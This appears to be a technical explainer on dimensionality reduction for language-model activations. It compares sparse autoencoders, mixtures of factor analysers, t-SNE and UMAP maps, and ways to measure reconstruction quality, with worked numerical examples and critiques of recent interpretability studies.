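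Plaut proposes recovering the principal components from the decoder's weights by singular value decomposition, which factorises a matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by size. In a test that reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 16 factors, this gave nearly the same directions as PCA, apart from sign. Plaut presents the method as a hypothesis because an earlier proof contained an error. It can't work for every autoencoder that minimises the squared error, because multiplying the encoder by any invertible r × r matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but generally changes the decomposition. The method probably worked in the test because Plaut also penalised large weights, which distinguishes between solutions that fit equally well.

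Making only the encoder nonlinear doesn't reduce the error below PCA's. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) credits Bourlard and Kamp (1988) with showing that projecting onto the principal subspace gives the smallest squared error even with nonlinear transformations. This holds when the decoder is linear, because all outputs then lie in a flat r-dimensional subspace and PCA already finds the best one. A nonlinear encoder may still find different factors. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that linear autoencoders miss completely, because they depend only on covariances.

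The decoder also has to be nonlinear to follow a curve. It could then turn a single number, the angle θ, into the point (cos θ, sin θ), and one factor would describe the days. But a continuous encoder's output has to return to its starting value after going once round the circle, so it takes every value between its minimum and maximum at least twice. The encoder therefore either gives different days the same number or changes very steeply somewhere, perhaps between Sunday and Monday, and the autoencoder reconstructs that stretch badly.

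### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a middle layer much wider than its input. The usual motivation, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. Those features can't all have perpendicular directions, but they can share the space if only a few are present at a time.

For an activation x, written as a row of p numbers, and a dictionary of q features, Bhalla and colleagues define the SAE by

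z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zD,

and train it to minimise

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z).

W is a p × q matrix of encoder weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the q numbers in z are all zero or positive. Each row of D is the direction of one SAE feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by z. R(z) penalises codes with many active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most implementations also add constants to the encoder and decoder.

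In the original version, R(z) is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of z. The rows of D must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making z small and D large. The penalty also makes the values of active features too small. Suppose x is a times one feature's direction. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9 instead of 1, although it has identified the right feature.

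Three variants from 2024 control the number of active features more directly.

- TopK keeps the k largest entries for each token and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, k per token on average. A complicated token can then use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens.
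- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold. Entries below it become zero and entries above it keep their full size. Since the number of active features changes only in jumps, training has to use an approximate gradient near the threshold.

Here is what each rule does to two tokens for which xW is (2.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.4) and (1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1):

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 |
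| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes JumpReLU features as nearly binary. A feature is either active or inactive, but an active feature can take any value above its threshold.

An SAE is an unusual kind of dimensionality reduction because it increases the number of variables while shortening the description of each token. The smaller SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained replace 4,096 activation dimensions with 32,768 features. With 64 active features, a token's description consists of 64 values and their positions in the dictionary. At 16 bits per value and 15 per position, this takes 1,984 bits, about 1/33 of the 65,536 bits in the original activation. The dictionary and the encoder each contain 134 million numbers,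 so the SAE saves space overall only when it encodes a large number of tokens.

An SAE doesn't reduce a whole data set to a few factors. Linear PCA with r = 64 uses the same 64 directions for every token, while an SAE selects 64 out of 32,768 for each token. Selecting them separately can improve the reconstruction, but it leaves the analyst with a table of 32,768 columns to interpret.

Extra active features bring diminishing returns. Bhalla and colleagues' TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, each with 32,768 features, explained 84.1% to 85.8% of the variance with 64 features active and 86.2% to 88.3% with 256. Quadrupling the number of active features therefore added one to three percentage points.

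### Two ways to represent a circle with an SAE

Although SAE features are straight directions, Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE could represent a curve such as a circle. A small group of features can span the subspace that contains the curve, which they call capture, or many features can each cover a piece of the curve, which they call tiling.

Capture resembles linear PCA. Counting two features for a circle, one for each dimension of its plane, requires coefficients that can be negative. SAE entries can't be negative, so two features reach only the wedge between their directions, and a circle around the origin needs at least three. With four features, pointing right, up, left and down, the encoder equation gives an exact answer, but none of the features represents a particular day. Tuesday is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up", and Thursday is 0.90 of "left" plus 0.43 of "up".

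In a tiled version, each of seven features points in the direction of one day. Monday activates only the Monday feature, with a value of 1, and a moment between two days can activate both days' features. These features are much easier to name, but the dictionary doesn't record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

Both versions reproduce the seven days exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same, but the sparsity penalty favours tiling. The entries of z add up to 1 for every day in the tiled version and to an average of 1.27 with the four spanning features. Tiling also needs only one active feature per day, while capture needs two for every day except Monday. Room in an SAE's dictionary therefore tends to favour tiling, while a lack of room tends to favour using four features rather than seven. Bhalla and colleagues likewise expect tiling once a curve has more features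 available than its subspace has dimensions.

They distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, each feature covers its own piece of the curve with little overlap, as in the example above. In dilution, several redundant features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. For example, an SAE might have features for Monday, the start of the week, working days and Mondays in news reports, all of which are active together on some tokens.

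They also prove that capture must occur if the dictionary already includes a group of features that exactly spans the curve's subspace and no two features in the dictionary are too similar. For a subspace with s dimensions, the absolute inner product of any two features has to be below 1/(2s − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle.

These conditions are very restrictive. Any three lines in a plane include two that are at most 60 degrees apart, which gives an inner product of at least 1/2. The theorem therefore excludes every dictionary with three or more features in the plane of the circle, but an SAE without negative coefficients needs at least three features there. The proof avoids this problem by replacing the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that allows negative coefficients. The theorem is probably best read as describing when capture is possible in principle.

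### What SAEs do in practice

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed the 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each observation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million observations, with k from 3 to 25.

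To measure capture, they set all features to zero except the few whose directions accounted for most of a shape's variance, then checked how much of the shape remained. Capture was best with about four active features (k = 4). With fewer, unrelated groups shared the pieces of a shape, and with many more, redundant features became active at each point.

The peak at four active features is surprising. The eight kinds of shape occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them together need about ten numbers. An SAE with four active features can't have a full spanning group active for every shape at once. The peak may only show that a few features reproduce much of each shape. This is weaker than capture as the theory defines it, which requires the same features to stay active at every point on the shape.

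For the test on Llama-3.1-8B, they trained five types of SAE (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on 500 million tokens of general text. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the dictionary in nested groups so that the smaller groups also have to reconstruct the activation on their own. They kept the 16 of 25 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance and examined nine concepts, including days, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

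Averaged over concepts and SAE types, adding more of a concept's best features kept increasing the share of its variance they reproduced, long after the number of features exceeded the dimension of the concept's subspace. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute concepts. They describe diluted groups as often ten times larger than the dimension, which the ban on negative feature activations doesn't explain, because using a separate feature for each direction along an axis only doubles the number needed.

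The individual features fit this account. For the days, different features responded most strongly to different parts of the circle. For the years, most SAEs had some features that depended on the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that depended on the decade. Identifying a year therefore takes a combination of features.

Tiling also affects attempts to steer a model by strengthening one feature. On the circle, adding one unit of the Monday direction to Thursday gives (0.10, 0.43), a point well inside the circle that corresponds to no day. To get from Thursday to Monday, steering has to follow the curve, using the features in between. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why steering with single SAE features often works badly, and why SAEs trained from different seeds can divide the same curve differently.

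If a concept is spread over many features, an analyst needs a way to find the features that belong together. Similarity of direction is a poor guide, because the directions for Monday and Thursday are almost opposite even though both are days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues instead record only whether each feature is active and fit an Ising model, which estimates a coupling for every pair of features after accounting for all the others. Features with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as in capture, while those with a negative coupling exclude each other, as in shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

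Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on a small test set of nine features, the three best for each of days, colours and temperatures. Couplings and the probability of being active together separated the concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. On a full BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers call the method a workaround because diluted features blur its signal.

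### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into regions and fits a separate factor model in each. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2012) traces the method to Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) and explains that it approximates a curved manifold with flat local pieces.

The model assumes that each activation arises in three steps.

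1. Choose a region j with probability πⱼ.
2. Draw r factor values f from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Set x = μⱼ + f Lⱼ' + e, where μⱼ is the centre of the region, Lⱼ is its own p × r table of loadings, and e is noise that is independent across activation dimensions.

Within region j, the activations follow the linear factor model described earlier, now with mean μⱼ, so their distribution is normal with covariance LⱼLⱼ' + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The density of the whole data set is the sum of the regional densities, weighted by πⱼ.

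To summarise a new activation, we first need its region. Bayes' rule gives the probability of region j as πⱼ times the density of x in that region, divided by the same quantity summed over all regions. The estimated factor values in region j are then

f̂ = (x − μⱼ)Ψ⁻¹Lⱼ(I + Lⱼ'Ψ⁻¹Lⱼ)⁻¹.

This is a projection onto the region's subspace that gives less weight to noisy dimensions and pulls the factors slightly towards zero. The rotation problem still applies to the factors within each region, so only the region's centre and subspace have a definite meaning.

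Tang and colleagues fit the model with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It estimates each observation's region and factors from the current parameters, updates the parameters from those estimates, and repeats. They warn that adding regions or factors soon leads to overfitting in high-dimensional data.

For the days, the model could use seven regions with one factor each. The Monday region has its centre near (1, 0), and its factor runs along the circle towards Sunday in one direction and Tuesday in the other. The summary of a token is then a day plus a position within it. If the points are spread evenly around the circle and we ignore the noise, the methods compare as follows:

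| Method | Stored vectors | Summary of one token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA, one component | 1 | one number | 50% |
| Linear PCA, two components | 2 | two numbers | 100% |
| SAE, four spanning features | 4 | up to two active features | 100% |
| SAE, seven day features, one active | 7 | one active feature | 93.6% |
| Seven centres only | 7 | the nearest centre | 93.5% |
| Seven regions, one factor each | 14 | a region and one number | 99.9% |

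Linear PCA clearly works better here because a circle fits in a plane. The local methods become useful when a curve passes through many dimensions, because a global method then needs a component for each dimension, while a local method still needs only one factor per region.

### From Directions to Regions

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models on a large scale. They fitted twelve mixtures to activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten factors per region. Every fit used 100 million activations, or about 3,000 per region in the largest mixtures. Each of the largest Llama mixtures contains 352,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

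Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", whose factors separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. A concept often spanned several regions. When Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

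They measured the mean squared error on ten million activations from Wikipedia and compared the mixtures with published SAEs. They also included a simple baseline that replaces each activation with the nearest of 32,000 centres. The errors are comparable only within a row:

| Model and layer | SAE | 32,000 centres | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
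| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

A thousand regions with ten factors do about as well as 32,000 centres without factors, or slightly better, so the local subspaces clearly capture real structure. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have lower error than these mixtures in all settings, but in their own figures the SAE's error is not lower for the largest mixture at Gemma's layer 18 or for any of the three at Llama's layer 8. At the Llama layer, even the nearest-centre baseline has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. An SAE with a large dictionary should not do worse than that baseline, so something probably went wrong with the SAE there, such as a mismatch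 in how the activations were scaled.

Mixtures scored higher than SAEs on interpretability, but the two were judged differently. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations into parts with each method and calculated the share of the total, weighted by size, that came from interpretable parts, which was 96% for mixtures and 29% for SAEs. Human annotators judged whether a mixture's factors placed the activation among similar texts, whereas a language model judged whether the published description of each SAE feature matched the context. A coherent SAE feature could therefore be marked uninterpretable because its description was poor.

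Another test was whether the parts correspond to variables the model uses. In one task the variable is the continent of a city, and in another it is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is how often changing the selected part of the activation changes the model's answer as intended. DAS is a supervised method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples.

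| Task | Linear PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Answer position, Llama | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

For these tests, Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the tasks' training data and reported results for the best settings, which may have given the mixtures an advantage over general-purpose SAEs. The division into regions may also have contributed little. A single factor analyser, which has no regions, matched the mixture on continents, countries and languages. It scored only about 35% on answer positions, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that regions help. But linear PCA, which also has no regions, came close to the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The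 single factor analyser may have scored poorly because it had too few factors, at most 50.

The steering experiments compared moving activations towards a region's centre with adding an SAE feature's direction. The score combined how strongly the intended concept appeared with how fluent the text was. Moving towards the centre gave roughly twice the median score of the SAE method on Gemma. On Llama, the median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

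SAEs should reconstruct more accurately, mainly because an activation usually contains several concepts at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of one of seven positions on the circle of days and one of ten unrelated topics. An SAE adds features together, so it can represent every combination with 7 + 10 = 17 features, while a model that assigns each activation to a single region may need 7 × 10 = 70 regions. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for dictionaries of landmark points, whose landmarks can't approximate the separate concepts. A mixture of factor analysers can reduce the problem by using its local factors for some of the concepts, but ten factors won't cover many.

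The evidence is mixed on how much this reduces reconstruction accuracy. At layer 22 of Llama, Shafran and colleagues' largest mixture had an error only 18% higher than the SAE's. Bhalla and colleagues report that what appears to be the same kind of mixture explains about 55% of the variance at layer 19, compared with 84% to 96% for their SAEs.

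## What do two-dimensional maps such as t-SNE and UMAP show?

t-SNE and UMAP turn a table into a picture with one point on a plane for each observation. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, proposed a related method. PCA and autoencoders look for factors that can rebuild the data, but t-SNE and UMAP don't try to rebuild anything. They only try to keep close neighbours in the original p dimensions close together on the plane.

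### How t-SNE places the points

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, set out the calculation, which takes five steps.

1. Measure the distance dᵢⱼ between every two observations.
2. Convert each observation's distances into similarities that add up to 1. The similarity of j to i is exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all observations other than i.
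3. Average the similarity of j to i with that of i to j, and divide by n. The results, sᵢⱼ, add up to 1 over all pairs.
4. Give every observation a position yᵢ on the plane, and compute the closeness cᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) of every two points.
5. Move the points little by little to reduce −Σ sᵢⱼ log(cᵢⱼ/C), where C is the sum of all the cᵢⱼ.

The analyst chooses a perplexity, and for each observation i the software finds the width σᵢ that gives this perplexity. An observation with m equally similar neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of m, so the setting is roughly the effective number of neighbours for each observation.

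The sum in step 5 is smallest when each pair's share of the total closeness equals its similarity. Pairs with almost no similarity affect the sum only through C, which pushes all points apart. The fit therefore depends mainly on near neighbours, and it makes little difference whether two dissimilar observations end up far apart or very far apart.

### How UMAP places the points

UMAP starts from a graph that links each observation to its k nearest neighbours. If ρᵢ is the distance from observation i to its nearest neighbour, the link from i to j has the weight

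exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ),

and σᵢ takes the value that makes the k weights add up to log₂k. The link from j to i may have a different weight. UMAP combines two such weights, a and b, into a + b − ab, which is the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs if their probabilities are a and b.

The second stage arranges the graph on a plane. Starting positions usually come from eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Linked points then attract each other in proportion to the weight of their link, and each point pushes away a random sample of other points. The forces shrink gradually until the layout settles.

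UMAP's graph does not record how tightly packed the observations are. Suppose k = 4, and an observation has one neighbour at distance 1 and three at distance 2. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1 and the weights must add up to log₂4 = 2, so each of the others gets 1/3. If all the distances were ten times as large, ρᵢ and σᵢ would also be ten times as large and the weights would stay the same. A tight cluster and a diffuse one can therefore produce identical graphs. This follows from the theory behind UMAP, which treats the data as evenly spread over a manifold. t-SNE loses the same information, because its σᵢ also adapts to the distances around each observation.

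### No formula for new observations

Linear PCA places a new observation by projecting it onto r directions. t-SNE and UMAP optimise the map positions directly, so they produce n positions but no rule for placing another observation. Strictly, adding one means rerunning the whole optimisation, though UMAP software can add points to a finished map by optimising further. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, describe a parametric version of UMAP that trains a neural network to output the positions, and DensMAP, which tries to preserve density.

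These maps also have no formula for converting a map position back to p measurements, so they have no loadings or explained variance. Their axes have no meaning because both methods use only the distances between map points, so any rotation of the map fits equally well.

### Where the map jumps

To study the missing formula, Liu and colleagues add one observation x to a finished map, keep the other points fixed and find the best position for x. Repeating this for every possible x gives an approximate map of the whole original space. The approximation requires that one extra observation hardly moves the others. In tests with 5,000 observations, adding one changed the layout by about 3% to 4% of its overall size. Each run with the added observation started from the positions found without it, so these tests don't measure how much a map changes with a fresh random start.

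They then drew 500 points from two overlapping normal distributions in two dimensions, but the map showed two well-separated clusters. When they moved an extra point along the line between the two centres, its best position in the map was in one cluster at 47% of the way and in the other at 48%. Since the data were already two-dimensional, the data themselves were a perfect map, so the loss of dimensions can't explain the gap between the clusters.

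This happens because attraction in t-SNE weakens with distance. A similar observation at map distance d pulls with a strength proportional to d/(1 + d²), which falls once d exceeds 1. Suppose two clusters are at −10 and 10, and a point equally similar to both is at 1. The nearer cluster is 9 away and pulls with strength 9/82 = 0.110, while the other is 11 away and pulls with strength 11/122 = 0.090. The point moves towards the nearer cluster, which increases the imbalance. An ambiguous observation therefore cannot stay in the middle, and a slight difference in similarity determines which side it joins. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for clusters that are far apart on the map.

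Low perplexity causes a different problem. When only a few neighbours count, points get stuck in the many positions from which no small move improves the fit. The map then breaks into small clusters at arbitrary places, even when the data have no clusters. Raising the perplexity usually fixes this, but it doesn't remove the larger jumps. At a perplexity of 150, t-SNE still split a smooth rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points into two pieces.

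Liu and colleagues propose two scores for finding unreliable points.

- The perturbation score shifts one observation by a fixed length along each of the first three principal directions, both forwards and backwards, and records how far its map position moves at most. High values mark points near a large jump.
- The singularity score is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the point's position. When the loss is nearly flat around a point, this eigenvalue is close to zero, and a tiny change in the data can move the point a long way. High values scattered all over the map suggest that the perplexity is too low.

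They recommend raising the perplexity until the highest singularity scores stop falling quickly, but not much further, because a very high perplexity can merge real clusters.

In one test, they mapped an image classifier's activations for familiar photographs and unfamiliar textures. Some textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars, where a viewer would mistake them for ordinary members. In those clusters, a texture had a higher perturbation score than a familiar image about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for a kernel PCA detector and 50% for guessing, so the score is useful but far from reliable. Computing it exactly takes 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points, although shortcuts reduce the average to half a second per point. The singularity scores for all 5,000 points take 16 seconds.

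### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness measures how many neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the data, and how far off the false ones were. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, give the formula

T(k) = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ(j) − k).

For each observation i, the inner sum covers only false neighbours, which are among the k nearest to i on the map but not among the k nearest in the data. The rank rᵢ(j) is 1 for the observation closest to i in the data, 2 for the next, and so on. The factor in front makes the worst possible map score 0 and a map without false neighbours score 1.

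High scores are easier to reach than they seem. Placing the points at random gives about 0.5 when k is small compared with n. With 10,000 observations and k = 50, a score of 0.995 means that a point's neighbours on the map rank, on average, about 50 places outside its nearest 50 in the original data (genuine neighbours count as zero). Many of the map neighbours could therefore be false, as long as they are still fairly close in the original data.

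The score also doesn't measure whether the map has separated real neighbours. If a map cuts a line of 1,000 evenly spaced points into ten pieces and scatters them far apart, nearly every point keeps its real neighbours. With k = 5, the trustworthiness is therefore still above 0.999, although all nine gaps are false. A high score can't rule out the tears that Liu and colleagues found.

### Maps of language models

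In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. They used UMAP to map the model's 2,560-dimensional final-layer activations at the fifth digit of the answer. The map showed ten regions, one for each digit the model was about to write. Each region contained three strands, for a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the column to the right. Wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between regions.

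The first two principal components explained only 18% of the variance and showed the ten regions but not the strands. Trustworthiness with k = 50 was 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. Wen and colleagues take the failure of PCA as a sign that the structure is nonlinear, but this is doubtful because their own linear classifiers identified the carry with 97% accuracy from the full activations. Some directions therefore distinguish the strands, even though they aren't the two with the most variance. The agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is also weaker evidence than they suggest, since both methods match neighbourhoods and can produce the same false gaps.

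Their checks in the original 2,560 dimensions are more convincing. Distances there changed steadily with the size of the incoming carry before rounding. Moving activations along a straight line between two neighbouring states also changed the digit the model wrote. Two wrong answers near the boundary switched after shifts of about 0.1 and 0.3, while two stable correct ones needed about 0.5. This experiment doesn't depend on the map, though it covered only one strand and a few examples.

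*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) compared the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, with those of MLP layers, which process each token separately, in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The two sets of outputs occupied separate regions in both PCA and UMAP plots. Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 100,000 activations and then placed 500,000 others on the map. Repeated runs gave very similar plots for GPT-2. For LLaMA, the separation appeared in every run, but in some runs a few distant outliers squeezed almost everything else into a small area.

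They traced the outliers in one of these maps. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 activations, at an ordinary full stop. Another had 137, nearly all at the same formatting symbol. The full stop and one of the symbols practically overlapped on the map, but the cosine similarity of their activations was only about 0.08, which means the activations pointed in almost unrelated directions. More data usually makes a linear summary more stable, but fitting a map on 500,000 activations made extreme outliers almost certain, and a day spent adjusting the settings did not remove them.

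For each pair of emotions, Choi and Weber trained a classifier to distinguish the two from a model's activations and used its accuracy as the distance between them. Their main maps come from classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), a linear method that positions points so that their straight-line distances approximate the given ones. They repeated the analysis with UMAP, choosing the number of neighbours that gave the highest trustworthiness. To test the maps, they rotated and scaled each one to fit human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, then counted the layers where the fit was better than chance.

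| Model | Layers | Significant with MDS | Significant with UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 36 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 |

Chance would produce about two to four significant layers per model. The match with human ratings therefore doesn't depend on UMAP, though the difference for Mistral shows that the method can affect the result for a particular layer. Another nonlinear method, Isomap, measures distances along the data's curve. With one-dimensional maps, it improved trustworthiness over MDS by 0.155 for Gemma and 0.099 for Mistral. It brought no improvement with two-dimensional maps, because the emotions form a V, which fits on a flat plane without unrolling.

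In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped tokens by 16 numbers that describe how each attention head in a very small language model affects the prediction of that token. Because UMAP distorts global structure and draws data as roughly evenly dense, they rely on which points are near each other. After 9,000 of about 50,000 training steps, a group of spaces and line breaks had separated from the rest of the map. The gap remained when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125, which makes it less likely to be an artefact. By step 17,500 the group had rejoined one end of the map. The map also grew thicker as the model learned to continue repeated phrases. They checked this in the original 16 numbers, where the second principal component's share of the variance among tokens in such phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

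### Which claims a map can support

Local grouping is the most reliable feature of these maps because both methods optimise for it. If many observations of one kind lie together, they probably have similar activations. The main groupings in these studies also appeared in linear maps or in measurements on the original data. The position of a single point is much weaker evidence, as the overlapping LLaMA outliers show. Points at the edge of a cluster need particular care because ambiguous observations tend to end up there.

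A gap between two groups may be real, but the map alone isn't enough to show that it is. The width of the gap is even less informative. UMAP's repulsion falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling a gap cuts the force to about an eighth. Once two groups with no links between them are well apart, how much further they drift depends almost entirely on their starting positions and the length of the run.

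A cluster's area and density on the map are also unreliable measures of its spread in the data, because a cluster ten times as wide can have the same graph. To compare the spread of two groups, an analyst should compute their variances from the activations.

The same applies to distances between groups. Wen and colleagues claim that the regions for 0 and 9 are far apart, so the digits don't form a circle. Their UMAP picture can't support this, but their measurements in the original space give it some support, since the steady relation between distance and carry did not hold for the strands that would have to cross from 9 to 0.

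## How should reconstruction quality be measured?

To compare two summaries of the same activations, we need a common measure of what each one loses. The usual choice is explained variance. If x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and m the mean activation,

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − m‖²,

where both sums run over the same tokens. The value is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that does no better than guessing the mean every time, and negative for one that does worse. For linear PCA on its own training data, this equals the retained eigenvalues divided by all the eigenvalues. The formula also works for methods without eigenvalues, such as SAEs.

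The tokens should come from held-out texts, which weren't used to fit the method. Otherwise a method can score well by memorising. An SAE that stored every training activation as a separate dictionary entry would reconstruct all of them perfectly but might do badly on new text. Held-out data don't solve the whole problem. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything with one active feature, and we would still learn nothing useful about the model from it. A fair comparison therefore also keeps the size of the summary the same across methods.

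Subtracting the mean activation, m, in the denominator also matters. If m has a squared length of 9,000 and the total variance is 1,000, dividing by Σ‖x‖² would give a score of 0.9 for guessing the mean, instead of 0.

### Outliers and rare features

Explained variance can be higher for a summary that loses every dimension but one than for a summary that retains most of the variance in all of them. Suppose one activation dimension has a variance of 900 and all the others together have 100. A summary that reproduces only the outlier dimension scores 900/1,000 = 0.9. A summary that reproduces 80% of the outlier's variance and 95% of everything else leaves 180 + 5 = 185 unexplained and scores 0.815.

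Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation reverses the ranking. With 1,000 dimensions, the outlier-only summary scores 0.001 and the other scores about 0.95. But standardising gives a dimension of pure noise the same weight as an informative one, so the analyst still has to decide which errors matter.

Features that are rarely active also contribute little to the variance explained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. In the version where some directions were active far more often than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

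Under the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore get a good score from the common directions alone, and a direction active on one token in 100,000 hardly affects the score.

In their other version, all directions were equally common, so frequency can't explain the result. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance even though only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in its dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so the task was possible.

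### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Explained variance also doesn't measure how the model uses an activation. To measure that, researchers run the model on held-out text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers on those, and compute the next-token loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. In the outlier example, it would show whether the model's predictions depend on the dimensions that the summary lost.

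Karvonen and colleagues turn the result into a score called loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the loss of the intact model, H* is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions do not increase the average loss.

Scores tend to be close to 1 because replacing a whole layer with zeros increases the loss so much. With losses of 2.5 for the intact model, 2.6 with reconstructions and 12 with zeros, the score is 9.4/9.5 = 0.99. Yet the rise of 0.1 in loss increases perplexity by about 10.5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It is therefore better to report the rise in loss as well as the score.

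An average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the probability of the correct token goes from 0.2 to 0.4 in one place and from 0.4 to 0.2 in another, the average loss stays the same, although both predictions have changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the full set of predicted probabilities with the intact model's at each token. But it is still averaged over tokens, so it also gives little weight to rare behaviour.

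### The error of kernel PCA

Explained variance in kernel PCA describes the transformed data, so we can't compare it directly with explained variance for linear PCA or an SAE. For example, k(x, y) = x₁y₁ is a valid kernel that keeps only the first variable, so one component explains 100% of the transformed variance. If the first variable is the outlier dimension from the earlier example, that component explains 90% of the original variance. If it is an ordinary dimension with a variance of 0.1, the component explains 0.01%.

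Gaussian kernels make large reconstruction errors hard to tell apart. After the transformation, the squared distance between two observations x and y is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which never exceeds 2. With γ = 0.01, original squared distances of 1,000 and 100,000 both become 2.00, whereas linear PCA and SAEs would weight the second error a hundred times as heavily as the first.

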